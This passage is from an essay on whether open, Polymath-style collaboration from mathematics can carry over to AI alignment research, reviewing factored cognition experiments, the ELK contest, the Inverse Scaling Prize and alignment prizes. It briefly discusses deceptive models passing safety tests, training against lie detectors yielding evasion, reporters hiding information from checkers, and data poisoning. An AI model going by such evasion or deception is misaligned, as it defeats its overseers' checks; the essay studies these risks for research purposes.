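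They argue that solving a famous problem used to require, in most cases, a new method or concept. Mathematicians then discussed it, gave talks about it and simplified it until students could learn it from a textbook. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable guide to how much people understood. A company that trains and promotes its models by that number can raise it without anyone discussing or simplifying the solutions.

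第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026) summarises two further objections. The first is that companies have announced some solutions too quickly to write them up properly, identify the new ideas or cite earlier work. The second is that teachers set problems mainly to help students develop research skills, and students won't develop those skills if a machine supplies the answer.

More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September, although Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, published a post explaining why he had not. The best reply came from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, one of the companies under criticism. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have changed before. Mathematicians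 came to accept proofs done partly by computer, and proofs that no single person can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. Nguyen writes that it "may take a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI system's output, as it does with some human work, and that this isn't necessarily a flaw.

Polymath8 supports Nguyen on this point, since Wouter Castryck coauthored a paper he didn't fully follow. Fortnow's examples also support Nguyen by showing that people write messy first proofs too. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a major result about checking proofs, and Irit Dinur later found a better one. Researchers also simplified the AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which shows that understanding can follow an AI proof as well.

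But Nguyen's reply depends on enough people taking part, and very few of Polymath8's participants finished reading Zhang's paper together. If an expert needs one working week to understand each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, one person would need nearly fourteen years to understand them all, and a hundred people would need more than seven weeks. Few people are expert in all the relevant subjects, so a real group would probably take longer. Nguyen's reply also leaves the concern about students largely unanswered, because people can interpret a difficult proof only if somebody has trained them.

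### Which findings survive cheap proofs

Tao observed that Polymath participants were good at gathering and testing known techniques. AI systems can now test such techniques faster, which looks like a reason not to assemble a crowd for that purpose. OpenAI's model solved both problems that Kalai had chosen for Polymath projects. It failed on other problems, so plenty of work remains, but there's no evidence that a crowd would do better on those.

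The finding about formal checking holds up better, because a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Szeider could check this for the Exponential Time Hypothesis because OpenAI had published its Lean statement. So open records are useful even when no stranger has contributed to the proof.

When proofs are easy to produce, the shortage of reviewers gets worse. A proof assistant can do most of the work of checking whether a proof is correct, but reviewers still have to decide whether it contains a new idea, how it relates to earlier results and whether anyone should build on it.

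Recruiting people for these tasks may be harder than it was for Polymath8, because AI can now do much of the work that drew newcomers to that project. Explaining a proof usually requires more background, and explainers have no daily record of how well they are doing. The cheat-sheet contest is one attempt to measure this.

The human advantage in explanation may not last either. Fortnow thinks Claude already writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model, and he suggests asking AI for help with a difficult step. He hopes that people, alone or working with AI, will produce simpler versions of the important results. If models learn to do this well by themselves, mathematicians will need fewer people to explain a proof, but they will still need time to learn it.

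## Whether the lessons carry over from mathematics to alignment

The mathematical record can't tell alignment researchers directly how to organise their work, but it can support an argument by analogy:

1. Open collaboration works when a problem is divisible, progress is measurable, contributions are cheap to check and newcomers can start quickly.
2. Some alignment problems have these features.
3. What made the difference in mathematics would make it in alignment.
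4. Alignment researchers should therefore open those problems to many contributors.

Each step is open to a serious objection.

### Whether the four features explain the successes

The opening premise is weak because people mostly drew up the list after seeing which projects succeeded. Sutherland's reasons came from Polymath8, which had every advantage at once, and Polymath1 succeeded even though nobody knew how to divide its problem.

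But Tao looked for such features before he chose the problem for the Equational Theories Project. The project's success is therefore a correct prediction, which is stronger evidence than an explanation after the fact, but it is only one case. Polymath1 is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because its group was small enough to share a single conversation.

The premise is still too strong if "works" means that the group solves its problem. Quick checks and easy entry let more people try, but they don't make a hard idea easier to find. The last finite question in the Equational Theories Project stayed open for two years, although anyone could test a candidate answer almost instantly.

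### Four alignment tasks

The table rates four tasks on the features in the premise. Entry cost means the knowledge, equipment and time that newcomers need before they can contribute. The ratings are inferences from what helped or hindered mathematicians, and nobody has measured them.

| Task | Divisibility | Progress measure | Checking cost | Entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a precisely stated conjecture in alignment theory | Low until somebody has an outline of the proof | Weak at first, then the number of lemmas proved | Low with a proof assistant, except for the definitions | High, though no special equipment is necessary |
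| Writing many test items for an evaluation | High | Good for quantity, poor for quality | Moderate | Low |
| Explaining parts of a neural network | High for single parts, low for how they interact | Moderate: how well explanations predict activity | Moderate | Moderate: a model, computing power and some training |
| Judging whether a training method will still work on much more capable systems | Low | None | Very high | Low for an opinion, high for an informed one |

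The conjecture comes closest to ordinary mathematics. The result on debate by Irving, Christiano and Amodei assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and somebody might conjecture that a version of it still holds when the debaters have limited computing power. Lean could check a proof, but there are no lemmas to hand out until someone has outlined one. The definitions also need more scrutiny than those in the Equational Theories Project, because "honest" has no agreed mathematical meaning and a theorem about the wrong definition may be irrelevant to real AI systems. AI is now good enough at proving theorems that an organiser might try a model before recruiting a crowd.

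Writing test items suits a crowd best. An evaluation is a set of tests of how an AI system behaves. One item might describe a situation where a model could mislead a customer to close a sale, with a rule for grading the reply. A nurse can write items about hospitals and an accountant items about tax returns without reading each other's work, so the variety of knowledge that Gowers valued helps directly. Reviewers still have to decide whether each item tests what its author intended. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on every item, 1,000 items take more than 330 hours of work. The number of accepted items is also a poor guide to quality, since half of them may be versions of the same idea.

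An organiser can divide a neural network among volunteers by giving each of them a few of its units, the simple components whose combined activity produces the output. One volunteer might propose that a unit responds to the names of cities. Another can use that description to predict where the unit will be active in a hundred new sentences, and a program can compare the predictions with the real activity. But the description doesn't explain what the rest of the network does with the information. Finding that out requires studying many units together, which is much harder to divide among volunteers.

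Nobody can test a training method on systems that don't exist yet, so researchers have to judge how it would work on them from theory, analogy or trends in current models. They could divide up the experiments, for instance by giving each group a different size of model, but deciding whether a trend will continue is hard to divide because it depends on how all the evidence fits together. According to *Can we safely automate alignment research*, other fields have similar trouble evaluating research, which gives people an economic reason to work on the problem. But mistakes in those fields may do less harm, and automation of other sciences may come too late to help with alignment.

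So the second premise holds for test items and partly for conjectures and neural networks. Critics can accept this and still object that the most suitable tasks aren't the ones limiting progress on alignment.

### Whether alignment is settled enough to divide

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, believes the main bottleneck is work that has to happen in sequence. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a public discussion of his view, quotes him describing it as the kind that requires "some researcher retreat to a mountain lair for a handful of years". His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry.

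Soares illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could do them all in five years. The other 100 split into four pieces, each needing 25 consecutive years of work. The whole project takes at least 25 years, however many people join.

He also thinks that talented newcomers tend to start their own line of research instead of speeding up someone else's. Adding more lines would not bring the solution any closer if every line took thirty years. But some are probably much shorter than others, and nobody knows which, so starting more should improve the odds that one will finish early.

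One contributor to the discussion suggests setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, on the assumption that perhaps 1 percent will succeed. If the teams' outcomes were independent, a hundred teams would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. This is Gowers's argument from luck, which depends just as much on independence. Separate teams could do this in private, so the argument doesn't support open collaboration in particular. Another contributor suggests relieving theorists of household chores and giving them expert tutors, which might speed up their work without dividing it among more people.

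John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has a broader doubt. He thinks people are generally bad at splitting up intellectual problems, even in ordinary business. When a lawyer and a business owner write a contract together, one knows the law and the other knows what the contract is for. Wentworth would expect an owner who also knew the law to write a much better one. He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems well. But a general method for aligning AI by dividing questions would have to handle nearly every question that came up, and one that people couldn't divide might be enough to make it fail. This is a strong objection to such a method, but a much weaker one to opening up only those problems that people can divide.

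*My decomposition of the alignment problem* argues for dividing the problem into parts. If a designer has to choose one of ten training goals and one of ten ways to supervise a model, there are 100 combinations to consider. If the two choices are independent, the designer can make them separately and consider only 20 options. But if the best way to supervise a model depends on its training goal, two groups making these choices separately may end up with a bad combination, even if each group chooses well. Much of the dispute is about how often alignment choices are independent, and the participants mostly argue from experience in other fields.

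One view in the discussion of Wentworth's *So you want to make marginal progress* is that only small advances on subproblems remain once someone has solved a field's central problems. One reply is that progress seems more continuous than that.

Polymath8, which refined Zhang's method, fits the first view fairly well. It is only one project, but if alignment is similar, an open group would be more useful after somebody has found a framework than before. However, researchers might not agree that they had found one. Experts could check Zhang's proof, whereas people can argue for years over whether a way of thinking about alignment is the right one.

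### Factored cognition

Christiano hoped that work could be divided much further. In his scheme, a person with little time to answer a hard question passes parts of it to assistants, who can pass on smaller parts. The assistants would eventually be AI systems trained to imitate what a person does in a short time. Developers would let several copies work together, train a new system to give the group's answers directly, then repeat the process with the new system. If each copy can ask two others for help, ten rounds approximate a tree with 1,024 workers in its bottom row.

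The working time is short because developers can collect many examples of what people do in ten minutes, but not of what they do in ten years. They also hope that if the early systems are trustworthy, the larger ones built from them will be too.

The scheme depends on factored cognition, an idea that the nonprofit Ought tested with human volunteers. Ought's *Progress update* (July 2018) describes factored cognition as answering difficult questions by splitting the thinking into small pieces for people or systems that don't know the big picture.

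Arithmetic is ideal for dividing among workers because each can do one part without knowing why anyone wants the answer. EleutherAI's *Factored cognition*, an experiment with the language model GPT-3, used nested functions such as *f*(*x*) = (*x* − 3) + (*x* − 2) and *g*(*x*) = 2*f*(*x* + 1) + 5*f*(*x* − 3). To find *g*(5), one worker can calculate *f*(6), which is 7, while another calculates *f*(2), which is −1. A third combines them as 2 × 7 + 5 × (−1) = 9.

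GPT-3 did better when it worked in steps than when it answered directly, but it made more mistakes as the nesting got deeper. The final answer is right only if every step is right, so with twenty independent steps, each correct 95 percent of the time, it would be right about 36 percent of the time. GPT-3 is now a very old model, so its error rate matters less than the way errors build up.

### Ten minutes per person

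In the autumn of 2018, Ought asked programmers to solve problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require some code. Each person worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for someone who had not seen the problem. Goldhaber and Evans (2020) report in *Solving math problems by relay* that 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four.

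This was not as bad as it sounds, because the relays averaged only about 70 minutes each, and a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. Ought's December *Progress update* (2018) reports that 15 of the 40 problems had fewer than five turns, so those groups had at most 40 minutes. Some players might not have been able to solve the problems alone either. Goldhaber and Evans think that relays with inexperienced players are probably less efficient than solo work, but they did not compare the two rigorously.

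The individual relays are more informative than the total. Players solved one problem in three turns by building quickly on one another's work. On another, 13 turns produced an answer that was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million. The longest relay took 41 people nearly seven hours and failed at least partly because of one faulty line of code. Most people could not understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find the error.

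One player describes spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The player made the most progress when the notes set out a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took about ten minutes and required no understanding of the larger problem. Wentworth heard a less encouraging account from a participant, who said that eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

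Polymath participants also had trouble catching up and spotting errors, but less severely, since they could read for a week before posting and could see the whole problem. The relay is therefore weak evidence about open collaboration in general, but it suggests that people can use each other's work much more easily if someone spends time preparing the next task.

In Ought's experiments with a program called Mosaic, participants could split questions into subquestions. Groups of seven to ten people worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, usually for 90 seconds at a time. A question that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. The organisers thought the participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time, and concluded that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly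 easy nor surprisingly hard.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought later switched from dividing the work of finding an answer to dividing the work of checking one, which is closer to what a reviewer does in an open project. In one experiment (Ought 2020), experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote true and false claims about them. For each claim they built a small argument from subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely.

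The researchers analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With the arguments, the group accepted 10 of the true claims and only one of the false ones, and so judged 69 percent of the claims correctly. But the researchers chose the cutoffs for acceptance after seeing the results. Two other reasonable settings gave 55 and 59 percent, compared with 51 percent for rejecting every claim. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step in an argument.

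One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats". He meant immature people in their twenties, and elsewhere in the review he mentioned that one had graduated from college. But the rebuttal had to be a short quotation, and no short passage made it clear that the activists weren't in high school. Ought also examined nine false claims that judges had accepted under a looser setting, and found that the judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them.

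A lemma in Lean avoids this problem because its formal statement includes every assumption the proof may use. Alignment arguments written in ordinary language are probably more like the film reviews. If so, strangers who each review part of such an argument could miss errors that one careful reader of the whole would catch. Ought expected larger arguments and better instructions to improve the results, and these small tests can't rule that out.

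### Where the analogy with mathematics weakens

Even an alignment task with all four features may benefit from them less than a mathematical task would. In mathematics, a theorem that passes the checks stays true, and people usually agree on whether it answers the question, but alignment researchers often can't count on either.

Alignment researchers partly disagree about their goals. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) describes a widely used approach that adjusts a model's behaviour through feedback on its output. Its supporters assume, among other things, that models will not easily learn to deceive. Work on "control" instead starts from the possibility that a model is actively trying to get around its safety measures. People using the first approach can treat a thousand tests in which a model behaves well as evidence of progress, but people working on control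 have to consider that a deceptive model might pass the same tests. The leaders of five AI companies have also given estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that range from about zero to 25 percent. Polymath8's participants did not have to resolve any comparable disagreement before counting a smaller bound as progress.

Results can also become outdated quickly. In 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into more readable parts, and deprioritized research on them. Volunteers who had spent a year labelling those parts might have found that few people still wanted the labels. A description of one unit in a network also applies only to that network, and its successor may have nothing similar in the same place. A good method for finding descriptions lasts longer than the descriptions,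 so an open project could try to produce methods, although that work is harder to divide among contributors.

Limited access to models is a further obstacle. Anyone could work on prime gaps, but studying a model's internal activity requires access to the model. Arb Research note that Chinese companies usually release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but not the training data. Outsiders can therefore examine these models without knowing what they learned from, but they need a company's help to examine its unreleased models.

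Computing power also limits the size of a group. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that a fixed supply of it limits how many AI experiments can run in parallel. If a hundred volunteers each propose a week-long experiment and the project can run ten at once, the last results arrive after ten weeks, and another hundred volunteers would only lengthen the queue. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the more general point that research depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw resources or the means of dividing and combining the work. Volunteers add labour, so they may not help a project that is short of computing power or ways to coordinate the work.

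The measures can mislead. Arb Research list a paper by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. As its title indicates, training a model against a lie detector may make it lie less or make it better at avoiding detection. Either outcome can improve the score, and a crowd competing to improve it would have no reason to find out which had happened unless the organisers also rewarded people for showing that an improvement was false.

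The lessons from mathematics probably carry over better to attacks on safety claims than to attempts to establish them, because finding a failure is much easier than showing that none remain. A single conversation in which a model misbehaves can refute the claim that it never does, just as a single magma can refute the claim that one law implies another. Someone else can check the result by repeating the conversation several times. People can divide the search for such failures by looking in different places, and they need to know little about how the developers trained the model.

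### Whether to open a suitable problem

Work on attacks is also where openness is most dangerous. Mathematicians can share a failed proof of the twin prime conjecture without this risk. A prompt that gets around a model's safeguards helps the developer repair them, but until then it also helps anyone who wants to misuse the model. Arb Research's list of Anthropic's 2025 research includes a finding that attackers need a nearly constant number of samples to poison a language model's training data. Developers can use this to plan their defences, but attackers can also use it to estimate how much work they face.

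Organisers can reduce the danger by collecting failures privately and publishing them once they are fixed. But participants then lose one of the main advantages of Polymath's public record, which was that they could build on one another's finds as they appeared. As a compromise, organisers could publish the kinds of failure found and withhold the exact prompts. This would still help some attackers, and volunteers would have to trust the organisers about what they had left out.

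Models may learn from the public record too. Arb Research describe the training data of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model as "severely contaminated", meaning it contained test material. A model that has seen the questions can score well without the ability or good behaviour they were meant to measure. Arb Research also say it could be dangerous for a model to learn about its own safety controls. An open project to write test items could publish some for practice and keep others private for scoring, as Tao and Davis did in their contest, but someone would have to decide whom to trust with the private ones.

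Soares's more far-reaching objection is that some alignment work also makes AI more capable. In his example, alignment needs 25 years of work that must be done in sequence, and dangerous AI is 26 years away. Research that brings dangerous AI two years closer leaves too little time, even if it also completes all the work that people could do in parallel. The numbers are invented, and closed research can also bring dangerous AI closer. The objection also applies much more to a new training method than to a list of test questions. Still, it means a problem's four features can't settle whether people should work on it in public.

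The lessons from mathematics also don't settle who should do alignment research. If strangers can start a task quickly and check it easily, it is also easy to hand to paid workers or AI agents, which are easier to keep on a project. The best reason to prefer outsiders may be their independence. A company that writes the tests for its own model has an interest in the result, and so may a contractor who hopes for more work. Volunteers can publish a failure the company would rather hide, provided they have enough access to find it.

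## What happened when alignment problems were opened to many contributors

Since 2014, organisers have opened alignment problems to outsiders through cash prizes, volunteer communities, weekend events and a discussion thread modelled on Polymath. Some wanted to answer a research question, but others mainly wanted to find and train new researchers, so their projects may have succeeded without producing a usable answer.

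### A Polymath thread about moral uncertainty

The closest copy of the Polymath format appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI risk. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* (2014) reprints the polymath blog's rules about offline work and the "quantum of progress", then invites readers to work on a problem through short comments.

The problem was how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. In 2009 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested imagining a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability of being correct. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. Delegates for a minority theory can give way on most issues in return for winning the few they consider most important. Bostrom and Ord had not worked out the bargaining rules, so the organiser asked readers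 to supply them.

Participants soon discussed a difficult case in which one theory holds that option A is vastly worse than option B, while a slightly more probable theory holds that A is a tiny bit better. If this is the only decision, the delegates have nothing to trade, and the majority chooses A. One reply suggested that the delegates bargain before they know which decisions will come up.

Another participant suggested the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. A simpler method would put the theories on a common scale and add up their preferences, weighted by probability. To see whether the two methods agree, a participant supposed that you have an equal chance of facing a choice between A and B or between C and D. Theory I has a probability of 2/3 and values A at 2 and C at 1. Theory II has a probability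 of 1/3 and values B at 1 and D at 2. Each theory values the other two options at 0.

The probability-weighted preferences for C and D are tied, because 2/3 × 1 equals 1/3 × 2. In the bargaining method, bargainers who reach no deal follow one theory at random, according to its probability. This gives expected values of 1 for Theory I and 1/2 for Theory II. If the two sides instead agree on A and on choosing C with probability *y*, Theory I gains *y*/2 and Theory II gains 1/2 − *y*. The product of these gains is largest when *y* is 1/4, so the bargainers choose D with probability 3/4.

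The thread also contains a correction to this method, made in the kind of exchange Gowers had hoped for. A theory with more delegates should have more weight in the product. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, *y* rises to 1/3, so D still wins. The participants concluded that bargaining can match the adding-up method only if the common scale changes with the theories' preferences and probabilities.

One commenter raised an AI version of the problem. If an AI system's values are a vote among delegates for several value systems, a majority of the delegates could vote to build a more powerful successor that leaves out the other value systems. Two workshops in Boston had failed to find a voting rule that prevents this. The commenters didn't settle the problem either, though one suggested that the delegates might agree in advance to reject such proposals.

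The organiser set up a separate thread for comments on the format, where one participant wrote that LessWrong had the right kind of community for Polymath and should give it a try. That was a prediction, so it isn't evidence that the format worked.

Five years later, in *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, richard_ngo (2019) was surprised to find no papers developing the idea, and listed the thread among the few available resources. A reply pointed to a new paper by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Cotton-Barratt had taken part in the thread, so at least one participant kept working on the problem. But Cotton-Barratt was already writing about moral uncertainty with Ord and William MacAskill in 2014, and might well have written the later paper without the thread.

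### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

A prize can attract people who would not join a long discussion. In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano began offering money for good work on alignment, without setting a particular problem. They had planned to pay out $5,000, but received more than 40 entries in two months and gave six winners a total of $15,000. In *AI alignment prize winners and next round* (2018), they called the prize "a success" and said they had not dared to hope for so many good entries.

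The number of entries then fell sharply. Sempere, in *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives the figures for each round.

| Round | Entries | Winners | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

The payments add up to $60,000, although Sempere gives the total as $50,000. The organisers said the obstacles were that the prize lacked prestige and that running it took a lot of their time.

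The last round paid out the most and drew the fewest entries, but this doesn't show that money fails to attract people. In the first round, at least, the organisers decided to pay more only after seeing the entries. Another possible reason for the drop is that many early entrants submitted work they had been thinking about for years and had nothing similar to offer a few months later. If so, the prize brought out existing ideas more than it prompted new ones.

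These figures cover entries and payments, so they don't show whether other researchers used the winning work. That gap matters because the organisers assessed the prize in an early announcement, after one round, when the number of entries looked very encouraging. The last round drew a quarter as many entries as the first.

### A contest with a list of counterexamples

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Christiano, ran a contest on a much more specific problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal as training AI models to answer straightforward questions honestly when they already have the relevant information.

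In ARC's main example, an AI system predicts what a security camera pointed at a diamond will record. A thief takes the diamond and blocks the camera's view with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. The video looks normal, but the system's internal state may contain information about the theft. Developers could train another program, called a reporter, to read this internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

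The problem is hard because two very different reporters can do equally well in training. A direct translator turns the information in the internal state into a true answer. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. People can grade only the answers they can check, and in those cases both reporters give the same answer. Their answers differ when the video fools people, which is when a true answer is most useful.

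Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the direct translator even in the worst case. ARC published a list of conditions under which earlier proposals had failed. A proposal qualified for a prize if ARC would need a new counterexample to defeat it. This gave the contest a rough measure of progress, though nobody could tell how many more counterexamples there were.

Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. If the video is identical whether the diamond is safe or stolen, a human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator gives different answers. But a reporter could also vary its answers by using the internal state to pick at random among the situations that fit the video. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only an honourable mention.

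Others proposed rewarding the reporter if its answers helped a second AI system with some task, on the theory that true answers would be more useful than guesses. ARC objected that the reporter could pass information to the second system through its choice of words. Some entrants tried to prevent this by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. To defeat these versions, ARC had to also assume that the reporter could hide information in details people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. These proposals won prizes.

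The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people who had entered its ELK contest by 14 January. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists awards to eight people, totalling $70,000. By the end of the contest a month later, ARC had received 197 proposals. It gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

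Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. ARC had reserved it for a proposal that was new to ARC and either seemed promising enough or would take a new idea to defeat. In Metaculus' *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022), 25 forecasters had put the chance of such an award at 31 percent.

Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC's researchers had underestimated how similar the proposals would be, and could sort about 90 percent of them into a few families. Such similarity can weaken Gowers's argument that a larger group is more likely to get lucky. If each of 197 independent proposals had a 2 percent chance of containing the crucial idea, the chance that at least one did would be about 98 percent. If the proposals amounted to only 20 different ideas, it would be about 33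 percent. The 2 percent and the 20 are invented for illustration.

The entry process probably added to the overlap, because entrants sent their proposals to ARC in separate documents, whereas Polymath participants could see when somebody had already tried an idea. ARC reduced the overlap somewhat by answering questions in public and reserving the right to post common ideas with their counterexamples. But people who read the same explanation of a problem may also think of the same solutions independently, so a public discussion would have saved some effort but might not have produced more varied ideas.

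Checking the proposals relied on expert judgement. ARC acknowledged making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It warned that failing to win a prize was not a reliable sign that a proposal had little value. Even at an hour each, reviewing 197 proposals would take one person about five weeks of full-time work, and only someone who knew the problem well could do it.

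### A contest for finding failures

The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize asked for examples of a problem instead of a solution. Language models usually get better at a task as developers make them larger or train them on more data, but entrants had to find tasks at which models got worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the contest and its results.

Each entry was a set of at least 300 questions with correct answers. In one question from Gabriel Recchia's entry, models had to express 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, choosing between 94000, which is correct, and 93786.33, which has two decimal places. Small models guessed, while many larger ones consistently rounded to two decimal places and so did worse than chance.

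The organisers could do much of the checking by computer. They ran the entries on several families of models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants could not test beforehand. This made it harder to win with questions that confused only one model. If entrants supplied wrong answers, deliberately or by mistake, better models would seem to do worse, so the organisers had paid workers answer at least 50 questions from each winning task. The workers agreed with the entrants' answers 98 to 100 percent of the time.

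The contest had two rounds, with 50 entries in the first and 49 in the second. After the first, the organisers gave entrants feedback and let them improve their work, and two first-round winners updated their datasets. In the end, eleven entries won third prizes of $5,000. The winning datasets contained about 37,500 questions, more than half of them from Recchia.

The organisers gave away only $55,000, or 22 percent of the $250,000 prize pool reported in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Nobody won the $100,000 grand prize or any of the five $20,000 second prizes. Many of the tasks did make larger models perform worse, which a computer could measure. But people had to judge how important the failure was, and the entrants had not shown convincingly that it would have serious consequences in the real world.

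Other researchers soon used the datasets. Wei and colleagues, at Google, tested the eleven tasks on a model trained with about five times as much computing power as any in the contest. As the models grew, performance kept getting worse on only four tasks. It fell and then rose again on six, and improved throughout on one. When they added one worked example to the prompt, performance no longer fell steadily on any of the four.

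They suggested that many of the tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. In Recchia's questions, the easier task would be rounding to decimal places. A small model can do neither task, a medium-sized one does the easier task by mistake, and a large one can do the intended task. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks that Google counted as recovering, the larger models still did worse than the small ones. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on one of the winning tasks, and it did well.

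The original finding, that larger models do worse on these tasks, was partly out of date within months. The datasets were still useful because researchers could run them on new models and see where the trend reversed. All these models are now old, but the episode suggests that an open alignment project may do better to collect tests that people can rerun than conclusions about current systems.

### What the organisers got for their effort

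The prizes and the LessWrong thread differed in most of the ways that mattered in mathematics.

| | LessWrong thread | AI Alignment Prize | ELK contest | Inverse Scaling Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisibility | Low, since everyone discussed one model | High, since entrants chose their own topics | High, but many proposals overlapped | High, since each task stood alone |
| Checking | Other participants | Organisers' judgement | Experts looking for counterexamples | Programs, paid workers and reviewers |
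| Coordination | One shared discussion | Took too much of the organisers' time | A public list of counterexamples | A common format, with feedback between rounds |
| Credit | A username on each comment | Money and recognition | Money and recognition | Money and authorship |
| Retention | One participant later wrote a related paper | Entries fell by 75 percent | A single contest | Two winners improved their work |

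The Inverse Scaling Prize has the clearest record of results that other people used. It also came closest to the conditions that helped in mathematics, because the work split into independent pieces that were fairly easy to check. The AI Alignment Prize was just as easy to divide, but its organisers had to compare essays on unrelated subjects and had no measure of progress. This fits the idea that dividing a problem is not enough if the contributions are hard to check.

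Four cases can't establish this, though, especially as the projects had such different goals. Finding a question that confuses a language model is much easier than finding a training method that works in the worst case. Even if ARC had been able to check every proposal by computer, the contest might have produced no solution. The comparison better supports the narrower claim that outsiders can help find failures, which the mathematical record could only suggest.

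The awards cost a modest amount per entry in all three contests, about $560 for the Inverse Scaling Prize, $610 for the AI Alignment Prize and $1,390 for ELK. These averages leave out the organisers' time, which may well have cost more than the awards, and the time of the people who won nothing.

The Inverse Scaling Prize also handled credit better than most contests. Seventeen people behind the winning tasks became coauthors of the paper, including one under the pseudonym "The Floating Droid". A young researcher could list both a publication and a prize. The people behind the other 88 entries got neither, even if their tasks had helped the organisers understand what to look for. Contests also don't normally leave a public record of who influenced whose entry, as Polymath does.

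### Recruiting researchers

ARC's decision to pay for ideas it already knew makes more sense as a way to find and train people. According to the contest rules, a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Someone who independently reaches an idea that took ARC's researchers months has shown some talent for the work, even if the idea is no use to ARC.

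There is some evidence that winners went on to do alignment research. Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, appears in Arb Research's 2025 list of people working on safety at Anthropic. But people able to win such a prize might have entered the field anyway. Estimating the contest's effect would require comparing the winners with people of similar interests and ability who did not compete.

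Hackathons are cheaper and shorter. In July 2024, Jacques, an independent alignment researcher, helped organise one with Apart Research, which runs such events. Participants had a weekend, online or in person, to build tools that would speed up alignment research, with prizes totalling $2,000. They did not need advanced knowledge of AI, which removes much of the barrier that kept interested students from contributing to Polymath8.

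One of the problems Jacques suggested to participants was that researchers struggle to turn quick experiments into full projects. They can run a simple experiment in 24 hours, but need much longer to repeat it with other models and datasets. A weekend hackathon produces more promising first attempts, which may not be what the field lacks. It would therefore be better to judge the event by how many of its tools researchers were still using six months later. The number finished by Sunday evening would be a poor measure of its value.

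Mentored programmes give participants more time than a thread or a contest does. AI Safety Camp forms teams that work on a research project for several months. Jacques, for example, led a project on testing whether models have abilities that could affect their own later training. SPAR matches less experienced researchers with mentors. Both programmes select their participants, so they are less open, but a mentor can break up a problem for newcomers and notice when they are stuck.

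Such a programme can succeed at training and fail at research, or the other way round. Suppose 100 people take part, ten of them later get jobs in alignment, and the group publishes five papers that nobody uses. The programme may have been a good way to find researchers even though it produced little useful research. If the papers are useful but nobody stays in the field, it has worked more like a temporary research laboratory. Adding the jobs and papers together would hide this difference. The ten jobs also don't show that the programme trained anyone, because it may have selected people who would have got those jobs anyway. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help separate the effect of training from that of selection.

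### Volunteers who build shared tools

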